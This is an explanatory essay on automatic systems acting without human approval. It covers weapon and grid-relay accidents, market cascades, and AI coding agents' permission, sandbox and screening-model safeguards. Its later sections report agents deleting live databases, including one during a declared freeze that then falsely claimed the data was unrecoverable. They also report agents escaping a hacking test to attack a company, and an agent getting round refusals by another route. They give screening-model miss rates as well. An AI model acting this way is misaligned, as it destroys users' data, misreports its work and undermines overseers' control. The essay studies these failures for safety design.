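GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, says the Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode and "malfunctioned," but doesn't identify a fault. It places the accident during an Iraqi missile attack. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the attack before dawn and the accident that afternoon, when a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. In that version, the Jarrett's gun was already in automatic mode when the Missouri launched its chaff. A needless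 chaff launch can therefore be dangerous if another ship's gun is free to fire.

In the second accident, on June 4, 1996, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack jet that was towing a target for gunnery practice west of Hawaii. Both crew members ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. The accident seems at first to be another case of an automatic gun choosing the wrong target. Suspicion initially fell on a mechanical failure, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

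According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), Japan's Defense Agency instead blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake. The article does not mention the gun's mode. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* presents the accident as a warning about fully automated weapons, but then reports, without citing a source, that a review board found the gun was under manual control.

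An order to fire does not prove that a gun is in manual mode, because an officer can also order the release of an automatic gun. This happened off Taiwan in September 1994, when the Phalanx gun on the frigate Cheng Kung shot down a Learjet towing a target, killing all four people aboard. The captain had ordered automatic mode because he worried that the gun would otherwise fire too late. When the crew told the pilot to prepare to pass overhead, he answered, "OK, ready." An officer released the gun, thinking the reply meant that the plane had already passed the ship. The crew had also not set up the remote panel from which the captain could have stopped the gun.

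So it is plausible, but unconfirmed, that the Yugiri's gun was in manual mode. In either mode, the officer's error was ordering fire while a friendly jet was still in danger, and a clearer mode display would not have corrected it. On the Jarrett, neither account describes anyone deciding to shoot at the chaff, so the gun's setting mattered much more there.

### Making the mode hard to mistake

A display should show the active mode to the person giving the orders, not just to the crew at the machine. The word "automatic" may not be enough for a director who has forgotten what it implies, but a warning such as "making a launcher ready will fire at this track" would state the consequence of the next step. The display also has to reflect the machine's real state. Knight's staff wrongly believed that all eight servers had the new code, and a program that checked the version on each server could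 have corrected them.

The step that releases an action needs a name that nobody uses for anything else. Just after midnight on October 2, 1992, officers on the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga were simulating an attack on nearby allied ships during an exercise. They approved a request to "arm and tune" the missiles without knowing that the missile crew had learned to use those words only before live firing. Nobody had told the crew that the attack was simulated, and when one of them asked whether it was real, the sailor relaying the orders said yes without checking. Two missiles hit the Turkish warship Muavenet and killed five people. The inquiry recommended standard firing terms, a checklist for exercises, and repeating orders back, according to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. Repeating an order back would not have saved the F/A-18, though, because the batteries understood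 "ready" correctly and the director needed to hear what they were about to do.

Companies should remove functions they no longer use, but removing them can also go wrong. Knight intended to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, but the technician missed one server. After any change, engineers should test the whole system, including how it behaves if they have to reverse the change. They should also test new procedures. If a Patriot unit had rehearsed its standby arrangement with a simulated missile, the crew would have learned that ordering the launchers ready would launch an interceptor.

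Automatic authority should also expire. If TWZ's timeline is right, the Jarrett's gun may have stayed in automatic mode for hours after the missile attack that justified it. A timer could have returned it to manual unless an officer renewed the setting. But if the gun changed mode silently, a crew could face a missile wrongly believing that the gun would fire by itself. The timer should therefore warn the crew well before it runs out, and the officer should have to confirm that the threat still exists before renewing the setting.

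## When automatic systems set each other off

When the Missouri's chaff set off the Jarrett's gun, the chain ended there because no other automatic system responded to the gunfire. In a cascade, each automatic action creates the conditions that trigger the next. The systems can be relays, trading programs or AI agents, and all of them may be following their rules exactly.

Suppose four identical power lines carry 1,200 megawatts into a city, 300 on each, and each line's relay trips above 390. Lightning knocks out one line. The other three now carry 400 megawatts each, so they all trip and the city goes dark. If the city had been using 1,160 megawatts, each remaining line would have carried about 387 and stayed in service. Each relay protected its own line without measuring how its trip would affect the others.

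The size of a cascade depends on how many further actions each action sets off, on average. If that number, k, is below 1, the expected total from one initial action is:

total actions = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or more, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of devices or conditions change. In the example, an extra 40 megawatts is enough for the first failure to set off three more instead of none. A system can therefore seem stable for years and then collapse after an ordinary fault on a busy day.

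### The Sammis-Star line

The blackout of August 14, 2003, affected about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northeast Ohio, where high-voltage lines started to fail at 3:05 p.m. after touching trees. Relays correctly disconnected the failed lines, and their power moved to other lines. The alarm software of the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed that afternoon, so its operators did not realize how weak their grid was becoming.

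At 4:05:57 p.m., a relay disconnected the 345,000-volt Sammis-Star line, which had no fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, treats this trip as the start of the cascade. The line was loaded above its emergency rating and its voltage was low, so the relay's zone 3 element, the slow backup that covers distant faults, measured an impedance within its reach and tripped the line as its settings required.

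Dividing voltage by current, as a distance relay does, shows how this can happen on a line of the same voltage with an assumed rating of 2,000 amps:

| | Voltage to ground | Current | Apparent impedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated load, normal voltage | 199,000 volts | 2,000 amps | 100 ohms |
| 150% load, 85% voltage | 169,000 volts | 3,000 amps | 56 ohms |

Overload and low voltage both reduce the impedance the relay measures, so a heavily loaded line looks electrically shorter. If zone 3 reaches 60 ohms, the relay will trip when the measured impedance stays below that until the delay ends, and an overload can easily last that long.

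The relay also measures the angle by which the current lags behind the voltage. During a fault on a high-voltage line, the lag is often about 85 degrees, while under ordinary load it is usually below 30. Many distance relays reach farthest at the fault angle, which helps them ignore load. But the lag grows when a line carries more reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing useful work. On Sammis-Star, the reactive flow was almost ten times its level earlier in the day, so the load looked more like a fault in angle as well as in size.

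The cascade began slowly and then accelerated:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:05:57 | Sammis-Star trips, cutting the 345,000-volt path into northern Ohio from the southeast. |
| 4:08:59 to 4:09:06 | Two more major lines trip. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumps from 200 to 2,300 megawatts. |
| 4:10:36 to 4:10:38 | Lines across Michigan trip, followed by the last 345,000-volt line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania. |
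| 4:10:39 | The flow from Ontario into Michigan peaks at 3,700 megawatts, as power travels around Lake Erie to reach Detroit and Cleveland. |
| 4:13 | The cascade is over. More than 508 generating units have shut down. |

Less than five minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, thirteen other important lines had tripped on zone 3, including some in Michigan whose zone 2 relays reached more than twice the length of the line, with no deliberate delay for backup. As the disturbance spread, it set off other automatic systems. A scheme in New Brunswick, meant for the loss of the province's main link to New England, disconnected 380 megawatts of generation although the link was still working. Around Cleveland, load shedding cut off about 1,750 megawatts of demand, but the frequency kept falling and generators disconnected to prevent damage.

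The task force concluded that the relays greatly accelerated the blackout's spread but did not cause it. Without the zone 2 and zone 3 trips, overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before they sagged into something. One smaller line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal load. The investigators thought that 15 minutes to an hour of slow deterioration might have let operators recognize the problem and disconnect some customers.

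That may be too hopeful about the operators, who had already missed an hour of warning signs. The investigators also suggested automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, which would not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Northeast Ohio had no such system, but their modeling indicates that one might have started shedding load by 4:09:06 and prevented some of the later overloads.

### PRC-023 and the loss of backup coverage

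NERC responded with a standard, PRC-023, on how much load a line must be able to carry without tripping its relays. FERC approved it in 2010. In its basic test, the relay must not trip at 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating, 85 percent voltage and a lag of 30 degrees, the conditions in the second row of the table above. For the 2,000-amp line, the relay's reach at 30 degrees must therefore be less than 56 ohms.

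A relay can still reach farther at the fault angle. In a common design, the reach at any angle is:

reach = longest reach × cos(difference from the fault angle)

If the fault angle is 85 degrees, the difference is 55 degrees and the cosine is 0.57, so the longest permitted reach is about 98 ohms.

A reach of 98 ohms may be too short for full backup. Suppose the line has an impedance of 40 ohms, the next line has 50, and infeed from other generators doubles the current on the second line. A fault at the far end of the second line then appears to the relay to be 40 + 2 × 50 = 140 ohms away. With a limit of 98 ohms, the relay does not respond unless other breakers first cut off the extra current. But with a reach of 140 ohms, it would trip on load at about 105 percent of the line's rating if the voltage fell to 85 percent. The utility has to choose between covering that fault and keeping the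 line in service when the rest of the grid most needs it.

PRC-023 settles this conflict in favor of carrying load. Utilities can recover some of the lost coverage with breaker-failure protection at the next substation, or with relays that ignore a wedge of readings at load angles. But a fault with a strong electric arc can produce readings inside that wedge, so the relay may miss it. Before the blackout, many regions had stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230,000 volts or more, which suggests their engineers considered the coverage replaceable.

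### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about half a minute of the first major generator trip. This time the danger was high voltage, and the devices that spread it were mostly protecting generators rather than lines. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls this the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

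A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb some of it. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises for its neighbors. If their overvoltage protection then disconnects them too, the voltage rises further.

Several things had left the Spanish grid exposed to rising voltage. Power had been swinging across the European grid that day, and operators damped the swings with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Staff connected shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 p.m. about 58 percent of that capacity was connected, with no time to connect the rest.

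Three large losses of generation followed:

| Time (p.m.) | Place | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

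Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when frequency is low, but high voltage was disconnecting the generators. Disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage, so load shedding did not fix the high voltage and probably made it worse.

Some generators disconnected too early. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants had overvoltage limits set below those in the rules, and that others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Particle.news' *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes*, a short news digest, reports that the first loss, at the Huéneja substation in Granada, was a trip below the legal threshold. The final report's public slides trace this loss to a generator's transformer and attribute the next voltage rise to the reactive power the generator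 had stopped absorbing.

Some protection also measured voltage in the wrong place. Many solar and wind plants connect through a shared substation owned by another company. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, explains that fast changes on the 400,000-volt grid raised the voltage on the 220,000-volt side of these substations, whose protection then disconnected the plants. A plant could have lost its connection even if its own equipment could tolerate the voltage.

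Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in Portugal, and Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. Some generators could therefore legally disconnect as soon as the grid exceeded its own limit, and the rest once it was more than 5,000 volts over. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the blackout to several interacting factors rather than to one company or device. The panel recommends better voltage control and protection settings, and defense plans that can respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

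### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell about 5 percent in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated for five months. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quote their joint report at length.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. The company's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

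The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. At about 2:41, they began selling what they had bought, often to each other. Investigators called this "hot potato" trading. In one 14-second period, high-frequency programs bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

All this trading raised the volume, which made the selling program speed up. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. The company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes this time, whereas selling the first 75,000 in a similar earlier operation had taken more than five hours, using some programs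 that also considered price and time.

By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, because further orders would have pushed the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and began to recover.

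Many individual stocks kept falling. MacKenzie's *The Five-Second Pause* describes how some trading firms' systems shut down automatically after large price moves, while staff at other firms pressed stop buttons because they feared bad data or news they had missed. These shutdowns protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers. Official market makers still had to quote prices, so their systems posted placeholders as low as one cent and as high as $99,999.99. Some customers' orders traded at those prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the stocks' 2:40 prices. Regulators later banned the placeholder quotes.

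### Disputes over who caused it

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, rejected the emphasis on one seller. It said that the fund company made less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. The claim about rising prices fits the regulators' count, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The selling alone therefore did not determine the price. CME had an interest in defending a customer and its market, and its figures don't rule out a feedback loop, since a small share of sales can set off many others.

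Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders behaved much the same during the crash as before it. These traders and slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts at once, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. Other buyers had to take the rest, and they didn't arrive fast enough at the prices on offer. On this evidence, a normal trading pattern became dangerous because one order was so large and so fast.

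*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that earlier trades triggered 95 percent of trading at the peak of the crash. That would mean a k of 0.95, so each trade made for an outside reason led to 20 trades in total, counting itself. The model behind the estimate infers cause from timing, so if two traders reacted separately to the same news, it could count one as setting off the other. American prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, of contributing to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing orders he meant to cancel, but how much his orders mattered that afternoon is still disputed.

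The five-second pause has fewer critics. CME Group credits it with bringing buyers back, and MacKenzie agrees that it was the turning point. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single case can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. MacKenzie was troubled that traders regarded five seconds as ample time to reconsider. That was long enough for people to recognize a bargain, but hardly long enough to investigate why prices had fallen.

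### August 24, 2015

Five years later, on August 24, 2015, the halts that regulators had introduced for single stocks added to the disruption when American markets opened after sharp falls in Asia. SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* show 1,278 automatic halts that day, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a single stock.

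Such a fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them. When some of the holdings have not started trading or are halted, the traders take a risk on every purchase, so they offer less or stop buying. The fund's price then falls below the value of its holdings, and the drop may trigger a halt in the fund too.

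Reopening rules prolonged the disruption. Some exchanges let the auction after a halt move the price by only a small amount, in some cases 1 percent. Suppose a fund is halted after last trading at $100, but its holdings are now worth $85. The auction can lower the price only to $99, so sellers remain. If trading halts whenever the price moves 5 percent, the fund soon falls to $94.05 and is halted again. The next auction can lower the price to $93.11, and the next halt comes at $88.45. The fund goes through three halts to approach a price that one unrestricted auction might have reached. One real fund, which held 100 of the less volatile companies in the S&P 500, was halted 11 times.

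The halts were only part of the explanation. Invesco's large Nasdaq fund, then called PowerShares QQQ, also had extreme price swings, even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on time. Trading in 80 percent of exchange-traded products never halted. Investors with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, still suffered. One adviser told InvestmentNews that orders meant to limit losses to 15 percent had sold at losses of about 30 percent.

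ICI, the American fund industry's association, blamed the lack of common rules for reopening. ICI has a stake in the question because its members manage many of the affected funds, but Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) also found that inconsistent responses by exchanges made the problems worse. The exchanges later changed the rules so that other markets wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock. The price limits in the reopening auction now widen in steps if buyers and sellers don't match.

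### Separation and pauses

Both blackouts stopped spreading when parts of the grid separated. In 2003, the disturbance weakened with distance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines absorbed it better than sparse ones. Eventually enough lines tripped to cut the Northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid, which mostly stayed in service. Inside the separated area, most of New England kept power because it had nearly enough generation, and load shedding made up the difference. In 2025, separation protected France and the rest of Europe, but all of mainland Spain and Portugal was in the part that lost power.

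A relay trip can spread a cascade or contain it, depending on the supply and demand it leaves on each side. Engineers can plan for this by choosing where the grid should split and checking that each part could balance its own supply and demand.

A market can pause to let people think, but a grid cannot, because its supply and demand have to match continuously. The five-second pause worked partly because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so a single stop covered the whole loop. On August 24, 2015, each halt covered one stock or fund, but the traders who linked their prices needed several to be trading at once, so halting one made the others harder to price. How much a stop should cover depends on how far the connections extend, and the rules that day treated each security separately.

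### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, parts can interact in unexpected ways, so people need time to work out what has gone wrong. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure quickly affects the next, so people don't have that time. Perrow argued that systems with both features will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He also thought the two features require contradictory kinds of management, because tight coupling calls for central control, but a complex system is too hard to understand from the center.

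MacKenzie applied the theory to the stock market in the year after the flash crash, when trading had spread across about 50 venues. He warned that attempts to make such a system safer could have unforeseen consequences. The trading halts of August 2015 are good evidence for his warning, because they came from a rule meant to prevent another flash crash. The Iberian blackout also supports Perrow. Europe had prepared load shedding for falling frequency, but high voltage caused a collapse that load shedding could not stop.

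The 2003 blackout supports him less well, because the dangers behind it were foreseeable but neglected. Utilities knew that trees could short-circuit lines, and some regions had already removed zone 3 because it could trip on load. PRC-023 dealt with the relay settings directly. North America had no blackout of comparable size in the two decades that followed. However, a smaller cascade blacked out San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico in 2011, and federal investigators again criticized protection that tripped too soon on overload.

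MacKenzie notes that nobody has tested Perrow's theory very systematically. Testing it would be hard, because its prediction of an accident "sooner or later" fits both a bad accident next year and none for 40 years. The interval can evidently be long, since none of the misoperations that utilities reported in 2024 led to anything like the 2003 blackout. Even in a tightly coupled grid, most errors seem to have a k well below 1.

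Perrow's two features, coupling and complexity, are more useful when treated as things designers can change. Spare capacity, wider voltage margins and trading pauses loosen coupling. Simpler settings reduce complexity, which is why Great River Energy preferred a shorter zone 3 reach. Such changes cost money and can create new interactions, so they make accidents rarer but don't rule them out. The record fits this modest version of the theory much better than the view that nothing can be done about such accidents.

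### Flash wars

In *Army of None*, Scharre extends the comparison to war. He fears a "flash war," in which opposing autonomous weapons respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before leaders can stop it. Trading firms conceal their programs from competitors, and militaries have even stronger reasons for secrecy, so neither side could test how its weapons would interact with the other's. Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way a stock exchange can cancel the worst trades, and war has no neutral authority to impose a pause as an exchange does when it halts trading.

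Automatic systems can form a loop only if each side's action triggers the other's. Most automatic weapons now in service do not meet this condition. Phalanx, for example, fires at objects approaching its ship, and a burst from its gun would rarely look like an incoming missile to a distant enemy, so two fleets armed with Phalanx could face each other without their guns setting each other off.

Armed drones with permission to shoot back at whatever fires on them could turn one mistaken shot into many. Suppose two drones on the other side each fire once in reply to every shot. One mistaken shot leads to 2 more, then 4, 8 and 16, for a total of 31 after four rounds of replies. If each round takes three seconds, this happens in 12 seconds. Limited ammunition and distance would eventually stop the exchange. Cyberattacks have fewer such limits, because software can strike many targets without traveling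 or running out of ammunition.

No flash war has happened, and leaders would still have to make several decisions before a skirmish between machines became a war between countries. They could treat the skirmish as an accident, as the United States and its allies have treated mistaken shootdowns of each other's aircraft. That would be harder between enemies, especially if people had died and neither government could quickly establish which side's machine had fired first. Scharre's comparison is therefore better evidence for a risk of sudden, unintended fighting than for a risk of flash war.

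Militaries can reduce that risk by letting a defense system intercept an incoming weapon automatically but requiring a person's approval to attack whoever launched it. An interception gives the other side's systems little to respond to, whereas a counterattack could trigger another response. A ship often has only seconds to stop a missile, but its commander can usually wait longer before striking back.

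## Giving AI agents authority to act without approval

An AI agent that writes code or places orders rarely faces anything as urgent as an incoming missile. Companies still let agents act without approval, often because waiting for a person is expensive or because competitors aren't waiting. But automatic mode is justified only if harm would arrive before a person could decide, nobody can extend the deadline or decide in advance, the trigger is accurate, and mistaken actions do less harm than late ones.

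### Four uses and their deadlines

The pressure to let a coding agent act without approval comes mostly from the time that approvals take. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user, who would have spent six hours answering at 30 seconds each. Waiting does not make the code worse, so the first premise fails. An agent repairing a website that has gone down does have a deadline, though an engineer can usually check a repair within minutes.

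The case for acting without approval is much stronger for a cyber-defense agent that disconnects infected computers from a company's network. Suppose malware doubles the number of infected machines every two minutes. If a security analyst needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and check the alarm, one infected machine will have become about 1,000. An agent that isolates the first machine within seconds may stop the attack there. The company can gain time by dividing its network into sections, but how quickly it must respond still depends on the attacker.

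Whether the other two premises hold depends on which machine the agent isolates. An administrator who copies files to hundreds of computers at night looks much like an intruder, so false alarms may be common. An employee whose laptop is isolated by mistake loses an hour or so, but isolating the server that holds a hospital's patient records could injure someone. The company could therefore let the agent isolate laptops without approval but require approval for critical servers.

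Defenders already use agents against fast attacks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff and its own agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Because people and agents worked together, the case does not show that people alone would have been too slow.

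A trading agent's deadlines come mainly from competition. If it acts late, the firm misses a profit rather than suffering a harm. A losing position does create a real deadline, but the firm can decide beforehand how much it is willing to lose and have a simple program sell at that point. The evidence that these agents trade well is also thin. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, 80 of which tested an agent's trades in real or simulated markets. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. An agent that gains 0.05 percent per trade before costs will lose money if each trade costs 0.1 percent.

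Power grids have the strictest physical deadlines, but these are too short for an agent as well. A generator can fall out of step in a quarter of a second, and a language model often needs longer than that just to begin its answer, so relays have to handle such faults. In 2003, however, the Ohio grid deteriorated for an hour while its operators' alarm software was down. An agent could have alerted the operators, who would have had time to decide what to do.

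The hardest grid cases last from a few seconds to a few minutes. In Spain, for example, the voltage rise left operators no time to connect more reactors by hand. A fixed rule that connects a reactor above a certain voltage would be fast enough, and engineers could test it more thoroughly than they could test an agent. For now, the argument supports using agents to advise grid operators, provided the operators can check the advice against their own instruments and so resist automation bias.

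### How agent products limit authority

The simplest limit is a permission prompt, in which the software shows the user a command and waits for approval. An allow list names commands or websites that need no prompt, and a deny list names those the agent may never use. OpenAI combines the two lists in its own use of Codex. The agent may reach expected websites, cannot reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

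Lists work badly for commands that can do almost anything. A seemingly narrow rule, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", lets an agent run a program that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and that many of those rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python.

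A sandbox limits what a command can affect, whatever its wording. By default, Codex has no network access and can usually change only files in the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The computer's operating system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the agent's cooperation. But much useful work, such as downloading a software package, requires access to something outside the sandbox.

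The newest method is a second AI model that screens actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the sequence:

1. The agent may read files and search through them without screening.
2. It may also edit files in the user's project, because the user can review those changes and reverse them.
3. Most other actions go to the screening model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.
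4. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

Like a distance relay, the agent can act immediately within a small area and needs further checks beyond it. OpenAI's version, in Codex, works similarly. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and a separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

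### What happens when people approve each step

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are willing to object to its overall approach.

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

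Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than real users. But evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The size of the typical change stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Some reviewers may have learned which agents deserved trust, but fewer comments and longer queues are more consistent with fatigue.

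Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what code the script contains.

Asking a person for approval more often can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards. One asks about five actions, and the other asks about hundreds, with a malicious one late in the list. A reviewer who gets that far is tired and more likely to approve the malicious action.

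Many people move from approving an agent's steps to watching it work, a role called being "on the loop." The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 percent. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 percent of work steps to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users step in when something goes wrong. This works only if they notice the problem in time, and the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

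### How often screening fails

The two companies tested their screening models on different sets of dangerous actions, so these results show a range and are not a ranking:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: the commands in the tester study | 11% |
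| Codex: invented actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
| Codex: invented attacks using hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The 17 percent figure comes from the most realistic cases, of which there are only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 30 percent. Ambiguous requests may be harder still. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 unclear requests, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions. Many of these were file edits, which the screening model never examined.

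Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, Claude Code's screening blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. An initial, more cautious check missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. A second check removes most of these false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In a protection engineer's terms, Anthropic chose to give up some dependability (catching real faults) for security (avoiding false trips).

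Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the full system would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones, along with 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, but after most of them the agent would only have to try again. The two dangerous actions that got through would matter far more if one of them deleted a company's records.

### Three accidents with live systems

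In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a maker of software development tools. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent needed his approval for any change. It still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

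The freeze was an instruction to the agent that the software did not enforce. Replit responded by automatically separating developers' test databases from the databases customers use, and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the stronger safeguard while an agent is working, because it holds even when the agent ignores an instruction.

A second database was deleted in April 2026. It belonged to the startup PocketOS, which was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and stored its data with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway's system, which carried it out at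 once.

Two boundaries were missing. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions sent by software took effect immediately. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these weaknesses more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

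The third case is disputed. In December 2025, an Amazon service that helps customers track their cloud-computing costs went down. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment," causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected," The Decoder reported.

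The two explanations are compatible, because Amazon's covers why the deletion was possible and the newspaper's covers why it happened. Tighter permissions would have prevented it under either explanation.

### How agents differ from relays and doctrine statements

A relay can only trip its breaker, but an agent with a command line can do most of what a programmer can. Narrow credentials, sandboxes and undo periods help because they limit the effects of even unanticipated commands. Forbidding particular commands helps less, since an agent may reach the same result another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant described refusing several requests, then watching the agent continue by a different approach. The participant could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

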